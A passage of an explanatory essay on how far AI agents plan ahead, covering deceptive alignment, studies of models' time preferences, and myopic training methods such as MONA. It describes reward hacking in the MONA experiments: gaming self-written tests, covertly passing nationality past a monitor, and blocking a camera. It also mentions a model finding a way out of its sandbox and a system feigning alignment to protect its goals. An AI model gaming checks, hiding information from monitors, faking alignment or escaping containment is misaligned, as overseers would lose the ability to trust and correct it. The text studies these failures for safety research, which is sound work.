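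Christiano's second mechanism is deceptive alignment. If a system acquired a long-term goal during training and understood that training could change it, behaving as its trainers want would help preserve the goal. The system could therefore score well whatever the goal was. Christiano argued that many long-term goals would lead to good scores in this way, but that few short-term goals would lead to good scores, the main one being the goal of scoring well. He gave about a 25% chance that deceptive alignment would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple fixes wouldn't solve it.

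The problem with counting goals in this way is that training doesn't pick them at random. Thorstad found the same problem in arguments about power-seeking. Barak also pointed out in the discussion that a system needs a long-term goal before it has a reason to protect one. Christiano himself called the mechanism speculative and said that only experiments could show which goals training produces.

A third possibility is that habits carry over from short tasks to longer ones without any deception. During a one-week task, it may be useful to hold on to permissions, keep backups and prevent interruptions. A model that learned these habits might continue them in a year-long job. The agent that collected surplus keys shows how training can lead an agent to keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. OpenAI's long-running model was also persistent, but only in pursuing its current task, so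 its persistence is not evidence that it cared about anything afterwards.

### Pressure to build long-term planners

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers have strong reasons to train for long-term results on purpose. For example, a company may want an AI that makes it as profitable as possible over the next year. Developers could train such an AI on long tasks, or on short tasks that reward it for pursuing long-term results.

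Safety training may also push systems toward long-term goals. Developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. They also don't want an agent to complete a task in a way that poisons drinking water a century from now. The training may consist of short conversations, but developers intend it to prevent harm long after a conversation ends.

A model can satisfy some of this pressure without a long-term objective. For example, it could refuse to help with bombs because it has learned a rule about bombs, without predicting what would happen in ten years. An agent that weighs distant harms in unfamiliar cases would need something closer to a long-term objective. Carlsmith also notes that caring about a company's profits next year is very different from caring about the galaxies trillions of years from now.

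He argues that people could sometimes achieve long-term results with a system that has only short-term goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but don't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time, and its only goal is the reward you give for each suggestion. If you can recognise a good step, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the money. The planning covers more than a year, even though the AI's objective extends only to your next rating.

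This works only if you can judge the steps and the AI can't take control of the ratings. Carlsmith lists other reasons for doubt. Developers may be unable to control which goals a system learns, somebody could fairly easily turn a capable short-term system into a long-term planner, and direct training on long-term results may work better. He thinks that much safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, doesn't require long-term goals, but that people may well train systems to have them anyway.

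### What training leaves open

The two sides disagree about which objective a system will pursue in situations its training never covered. Suppose every training task lasts T steps, and the environment then resets. One possible objective is the sum of the first T rewards, and another is the sum of all rewards for as long as they continue. In training, nothing a system does can affect any reward after step T, so both objectives favour the same actions. The score can't distinguish between them, just as it couldn't distinguish reaching the coin from running to the right in CoinRun.

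Barak, Edelman and Shah assume that a learned objective will usually extend no further in time than the training signal, unless something specific extends it. Christiano and Carlsmith think several things could, including late corrections, commercial demand and a system's interest in preserving its goals. The assumption seems a reasonable starting point for a system trained only on isolated short tasks. It is weaker for a system whose developers keep correcting faults they discover months later, because those corrections effectively lengthen the training horizon.

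### Money now or money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much language models value the future by offering them choices between sums of money. Each choice was between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $1,250 after a year, for example, the model gives money a year away a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8.

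A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, while a curve with a constant discount factor fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted better for models with higher scores on the MMLU exam. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the main analysis any models whose choices didn't produce a consistent curve, so the result doesn't describe language models in general.

They conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays. But the shape of a curve doesn't determine how much weight it gives the future, and a hyperbolic model can give it much less than a model that discounts at a constant rate. With a weight of 1/(1 + n) after n months, money five years away counts for 1/61, or about 1.6%, of its value. With a constant discount factor of 0.995 per month, it counts for about 74%.

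Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They tested 240 later offers and repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They then found the yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices, and scored how closely the choices followed that rate, with 1 as a perfect match. Some of the results were:

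| Model | Implied yearly interest rate | Reliability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |

These six include the lowest and highest rates of all 16 models. At 3.8%, $100 now is worth about as much as $104 in a year, and at 11.4%, about as much as $112. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.75, and it tended to be higher for newer models.

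The rates didn't fall steadily as models improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 5.4%, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a rate of 11.3%. Fish and colleagues also tested six of the models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in rates, and the names had no significant effect. This is good evidence that each model's rate is stable for this question, although a different name alters the prompt very little.

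### Do the two studies disagree?

GPT-4o appears in both studies, and the results seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that a constant discount factor fitted its choices poorly, while Fish and colleagues described them with a single interest rate and a reliability of 0.87.

Part of the explanation is that a single rate can closely fit the answers of a model that is considerably more impatient over short delays. Suppose a model uses a yearly rate of 10% for a delay of one month and 5% for longer delays. To give up $100 today, it would need to be offered about $100.84 in a month at 10%, or about $100.42 at 5%. In EconEvals, the one-month offers rose in steps of 10 cents, so only four of them fall between these amounts. The model would therefore answer 236 of the 240 offers as if it always used 5%, and its reliability could be high even though its short-term rate is twice its long-term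 one.

The questions also differed. Fish and colleagues told the models to choose for a user and explain their reasoning, so the models could work out an interest rate. The standard question in *Utility Engineering* asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. One study offered sums up to 30 times the immediate one, while the other never offered more than two and a half times as much. A person might well answer these two sets of questions differently.

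### Patience or financial advice?

Taken literally, the interest rates would mean that every model in EconEvals gives weight to outcomes many years away. A yearly rate of 3.8% corresponds to an effective horizon of about 27 years, and 11.4% to one of 9 or 10 years. No developer has trained a language model on tasks nearly that long, so the rates would be strong evidence that a model's objective horizon can exceed its training horizon.

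A simpler explanation is that the models have learned financial advice. Fourteen of the 16 rates fall between 3.8% and 7.5%, a normal range for a textbook on saving and investment. An adviser about to retire could recommend the same choices without caring what later happened to the client's money.

Choices about money are a poor measure of patience, even when people make them for themselves, because people who can save and borrow should choose based on the interest rate, however much they care about the future. Suppose anyone can save or borrow at 5%. Someone who wants to spend everything today and someone saving for grandchildren should both prefer $100 now to $104 in a year, because $100 saved now will grow to $105. Both should also prefer $106 in a year to $100 now, since the impatient one can borrow $100 now and still have $1 left after repaying the loan.

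Another test in EconEvals supports the advice explanation. When the prompt stated the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested made the matching choice in at least 94% of cases on average. So they could adopt whatever rate the user wanted, and the rates they used without instructions may be default assumptions about users. The test doesn't prove this, because a system with its own long-term goal could also follow such an instruction.

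The questions in *Utility Engineering* are about the model's own preferences, which avoids the problem that its answers might be advice to a user. But a chatbot has nowhere to keep $1,000 and nothing to spend it on. It was trained on a great deal of text by people who discount hyperbolically, and better imitation of that text would also explain why more capable models fit a hyperbolic curve more closely.

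Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* is closer to Christiano's second mechanism. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model favoured those futures. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. Deceptive alignment requires a system to act on this opposition during training, but the researchers say their results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

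### An experiment that would separate them

In a better experiment, concern for the future would lower the agent's score and be of no use to the user. An agent could run a simulated warehouse for one day and be scored on that day's deliveries. It could also give up some of that score to change what happens after its shift, when another program takes over. By varying how many points it must give up, experimenters could estimate the weight it gives to later results. If it gives up 3 points today to add 10 points next month, but won't give up 4, the weight is between 0.3 and 0.4.

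Maintenance would be a bad choice for the later benefit, because a sensible agent would assume that the owner wants working robots. The experimenters could instead use a benefit that the agent's training had rewarded but the owner now calls worthless, such as points on a counter that nobody will read. They would tell some agents that only today's deliveries matter, tell others that next month matters too, and give the rest no instruction. If the agents had only learned to give good advice, their choices should follow the owner's stated wishes. If some kept giving up deliveries today for later points after the owner had told them not to, that would suggest a concern of their own, provided they had understood the instruction.

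The experimenters could then test the premise behind the dispute by training otherwise identical agents on tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, then placing them all in an environment where consequences last for 10,000. If Shah's default is right, each agent should accept immediate losses only for benefits that arrive within the length of its training tasks. If goals or habits carry over, some agents should also accept losses for benefits that arrive much later. Small agents in mazes would need little enough compute to train in large numbers, though the result might not hold for language models. A system could also recognise the test and hide its goals, so a positive result would be more informative than a negative one.

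## Limiting how far ahead an agent is trained to plan

Researchers don't yet know how far an agent's goals can extend beyond its training horizon, but developers can choose that horizon. In myopic optimisation, they cut it to a single step, so training credits each action only with its immediate reward. An action that only sets up a later reward hack then receives no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.

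The bicycle that rode in circles shows the effect of myopic training. Riding 10 metres away from the goal earned it nothing, but let it earn 10 points by riding back. Myopic training scores each step only on its immediate reward, so riding away always scores 0 and riding closer always scores 10. The bicycle therefore learns to ride straight to the goal, even though the reward is as badly designed as before.

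Shortening the horizon also removes the reward for useful preparation. A purely myopic warehouse robot, for example, would never recharge. The designer therefore has to restore some foresight without bringing back the reward hacks that the shorter horizon prevented.

### An agent confined to one episode

One option is to let the agent plan freely, but only within a short, closed episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed such an agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

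The agent might be able to persuade the operator to do something outside on its behalf. But the operator can't do it until the door opens, and by then every reward the agent counts is fixed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents this as an exception to instrumental convergence, because power over the outside world is no use to the agent.

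However, the agent also has to believe this. Its experience fits equally well with its reward being whatever the operator types or whatever number the computer has stored. An agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting something outside that later altered the computer's memory.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent penalise models of the world that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. Modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone. They prove that as the memory penalty increases, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

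The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models need more memory, that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also sets no time limit on "eventually", so it doesn't cover what the agent might do while it is still learning. Nobody could build the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The agent learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, but it earns that reward by convincing the operator, who may not notice when a convincing answer is wrong.

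### Replacing foresight with approval

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that developers could use on real systems. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method draws on a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano for agents that choose actions by how highly an overseer would rate them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the current reward plus discounted later ones. Myopic optimisation keeps only the current reward, r₁, which is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA then adds an approval score, A₁, for the current action:

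r₁ + A₁

The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may think for a long time, ask the agent to explain itself or commission a research project, but must not wait to see how the action turns out. The agent still learns to take actions that bring benefits later, provided the overseer can see why to expect those benefits.

A perfect overseer would base its approval of each of the warehouse robot's actions on how many deliveries that action makes possible. With four steps left and a low battery, recharging scores 3 and delivering scores 2, so the robot recharges. With three steps left and a full battery, delivering scores 1 + 2 = 3 and recharging again scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the robot delivers.

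Unlike the robot that stayed in its charger to collect points, a MONA agent never adds up scores from different steps. Approval is a form of reward shaping, but because the agent doesn't add it up, it doesn't have to cancel out over the task as a potential-based bonus does.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best long-term policy if approval is perfect, a result close to Pitis's for γ = 0. If approval instead reflects the returns that a human expert would go on to achieve, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, asked whether such training could produce smarter-than-human AI. The proofs suggest that it could in principle, since the agent can choose better actions than the expert would, but they assume that someone can supply accurate approval scores.

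An agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting it directly. Another theorem shows that an ordinary agent has this incentive for every state and reward that follows its action, while a MONA agent has it only for the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by weakening a later inspection, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer who is judging its current action.

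### Writing tests, judging loans and blocking a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings they designed to make reward hacking easy to see. In each, they trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In one setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass those tests. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of these ten tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the tests' score.

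Suppose that thorough tests and trivial ones both score 0.9 for correctness, which contributes 0.09 after weighting. If the code would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, the total rewards are 0.79 and 1.09, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives both kinds a reward of 0.09, so it favours neither.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests the researchers held back. Its reward did not favour thorough tests, so it presumably kept writing reasonable ones because training did not discourage this.

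The result was clear across ten training runs of each kind, though the set-up was somewhat artificial. The model already coded too well to improve much, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, and they acknowledge that this probably affected training in subtle ways.

In the loan setting, the model summarised an invented application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

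Both agents almost entirely avoided penalties from the monitor. But the ordinary agent scored above 0.4, so the summaries must have conveyed information about nationality. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect its score.

The monitor may have mattered less than it seems. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still passed the information on covertly. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to get information past a monitor, but weaker evidence that pressure from the monitor causes this.

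The last setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. But the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. It earned 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. Pushing in both boxes therefore earned at least 1.5 points, while pushing in one as intended earned less than 1, so an agent that counted rewards from the whole episode always did better by blocking the camera if it could.

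In this setting, the researchers could calculate each agent's best policy at every horizon from 1 step to 50. With perfect approval, the one-step agent did the job as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even when the errors were large, some horizons gave strong performance without any hacking. The agent could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes.

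A neural network that started from a policy that always cheated learned to stop when trained with MONA. This result rules out the possibility that MONA works only by keeping agents from discovering how to cheat.

An auction experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other repeatedly, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Multi-step hacks don't always appear where they would increase reward, and we can't estimate how common they are from three settings chosen to show them.

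### When approval depends on the outcome

An overseer could judge an action more accurately by finding out what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. Each time the agent wrote a summary, a copy of the model that was no longer being trained made the loan decision. The score for that decision served as approval for the summary.

The reward hack returned when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality without openly mentioning it. The training was still myopic, but the approval score now included the reward that myopia was supposed to exclude.

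This is a reason to be cautious about hindsight feedback, even though it worked well for the shopping assistants. Feedback based on simulated outcomes can expose a false promise made in a single conversation, but it can also reward a plan that succeeds for reasons the overseer would reject. Developers may therefore have to decide whether they worry more about missing false promises or about rewarding such plans.

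Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible overseers by safety. The safest overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally, but this rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. They generally prefer an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, since people can often evaluate plans that they couldn't have made. The least safe overseer watches the whole task and passes the final reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

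A prediction market is an intermediate case. If traders bet on the final loan score, some may notice the information about nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without learning why the traders liked it.

Small amounts of information about outcomes may be harmless. In the comments on the *MONA* blog post he wrote with Farquhar and Lindner, Rohin Shah said that for an agent using a computer, he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. If the agent is booking a restaurant table and opens the menu by mistake, the overseer can then approve of going back. He expected an inattentive overseer to produce an agent that is inefficient and sometimes clicks the wrong link, but not useless.

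### What a short horizon doesn't prevent

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming setting, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which required no earlier preparation. The length penalty happened to remove the incentive to do this. MONA also does not stop a chatbot from flattering its user in a single reply, and the chatbot may even flatter the overseer who gives the approval.

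Developers have some control over how much an agent can achieve in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable damage. However, a single step may start a long program, which is also a problem for Osogami's proposed limit on consecutive actions. More capable agents may need shorter steps.

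The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would have scored it badly. Giving up such moves in Go would have no benefit, since winning is exactly what the designers want. But when the reward is unreliable, a plan that baffles people may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and they may be unable to tell which.

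A shorter horizon does not always make an agent safer, and a longer one does not always make it more effective. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths of three steps each, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and picks the better path by luck, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and picks the worse one.

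A short-sighted agent can stumble into a reward hack in the same way, if the preparatory steps happen to score well on their own. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than deliberate planning. They are probably right, since steps that look good individually rarely add up to an elaborate hack by accident. But because it can happen, they cannot prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

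The agent's goals may also not match its training. It might acquire a long-term goal from text, from an earlier stage of training or from habits that carry over, and then take a step now that commits it to pursuing that goal later. Myopic optimisation doesn't reward this, but it may not remove it either, because it addresses only the incentive that long-horizon training would add, which is one of several suggested routes to long-term goals.

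### An overseer that has to learn

The perfect overseer in the camera experiment calculated its approval from a policy that already did exactly what the designers wanted, which a real developer wouldn't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with a learned overseer. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another the probability that it belonged to a hack, and approval was the difference between the two.

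| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

Only the last row is new. Heath took the others from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. He reran their exact calculations for the same grid but did not repeat their full neural-network training. The agent with the learned overseer trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of the new results come from single runs. Farquhar and colleagues presented their paper at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference, in July 2025, while Heath's has not been peer reviewed.

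The absence of hacking in Heath's runs is therefore weak evidence of safety. In about 88% of cases the agent neither did the job nor cheated. An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the more complicated trick with the camera. As Heath acknowledges, longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

The design also gives up some of MONA's main appeal, which is that the overseer doesn't have to detect hacks. A classifier that recognises hacks has to be trained on examples that somebody has already identified as hacks. A learned overseer that predicted only usefulness would be a fairer test.

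Nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a much larger model or on a realistic task with many steps. Shah wrote in a comment on the blog post that the team had tried more realistic settings, but had found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. He expected this to have become easier since then, but the core team had moved on to other work, and he hoped somebody else would try.

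### Why developers want longer horizons

The strongest practical objection to MONA is that developers are moving toward training agents over longer horizons. Customers will pay for an agent that can finish a long job, and rewarding the finished job is the most direct way to train one. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that reward hacking may get worse on long jobs, because a model can exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions. As jobs get longer, the case for a short horizon therefore gets stronger, but the commercial cost of adopting one also rises.

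When a reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked, Shah replied that it would often lower the reward developers can observe, and that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. The paper likewise advises developers of current systems to try better monitoring first. That advice looks weaker after OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. But OpenAI hasn't shown that the model learned to do this because training credited its actions for distant rewards, so MONA might not have prevented it.

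Scoring every step also requires far more supervision than scoring only finished jobs. If an agent attempts a 1,000-step job 10,000 times, the developer needs 10 million scores instead of 10,000. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that scoring individual steps accurately requires expertise and careful annotation. People can't make 10 million careful judgements, so another model would have to make most of them, and its scores would be one more proxy for what the developer wants.

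The survey also describes a less drastic remedy, which keeps the long horizon but credits an action with the lowest reward that follows instead of the sum. Under a sum, steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 (2.0 in total) beat three steps that score 0.6 each (1.8 in total). Under the lowest score, the three equal steps win by 0.6 to 0.2, so an agent can no longer make up for a bad step with good ones. It could still benefit from preparing a hack. For example, if the agent's code is its weakest step, writing trivial tests raises the lowest score.

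The advantage of long horizons may also be smaller than it appears. In the programming experiment, the ordinary agent earned a higher training reward, which its developers could see, but did worse on held-out tests. A company that chose between the two methods by training reward would have picked the wrong one. The advantage is more likely to be real on jobs whose results anyone can check.

Farquhar and colleagues reply to the objection by making the horizon adjustable. A developer can let the agent plan M steps ahead and rely on approval for everything later, with M anywhere from one step to the whole task. Unlike a discount factor, this gives full weight to rewards within those M steps and none to later rewards. When M is more than 1, the agent's later choices also affect the value of its earlier actions, which makes the results harder to predict.

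The right planning horizon depends on how much harm an undetected failure would do. Suppose a longer horizon makes an agent's work worth 10 points more but adds a 1% chance of a hack that nobody catches in time. The longer horizon is then worthwhile only if such a hack would do less than 1,000 points of harm. The harm may easily stay below that limit for an agent that drafts advertisements, but it could exceed it for an agent that manages a hospital's drug supply.

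Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to find them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. The argument for a short horizon is persuasive for some high-stakes jobs, and developers who accept it can still use long-horizon training elsewhere.

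Choosing the planning horizon this way assumes that developers can estimate the chance of a hack nobody will notice, which is close to a contradiction. Even with a good estimate, they may let agents plan too far ahead, because they benefit from a more effective agent while other people bear much of the harm from a failure. If only one company shortens its agents' horizon, it could lose customers to competitors. The law might therefore have to limit the horizon for the most dangerous systems, and regulators would again have to decide what counts as a step and how far ahead an agent is planning.
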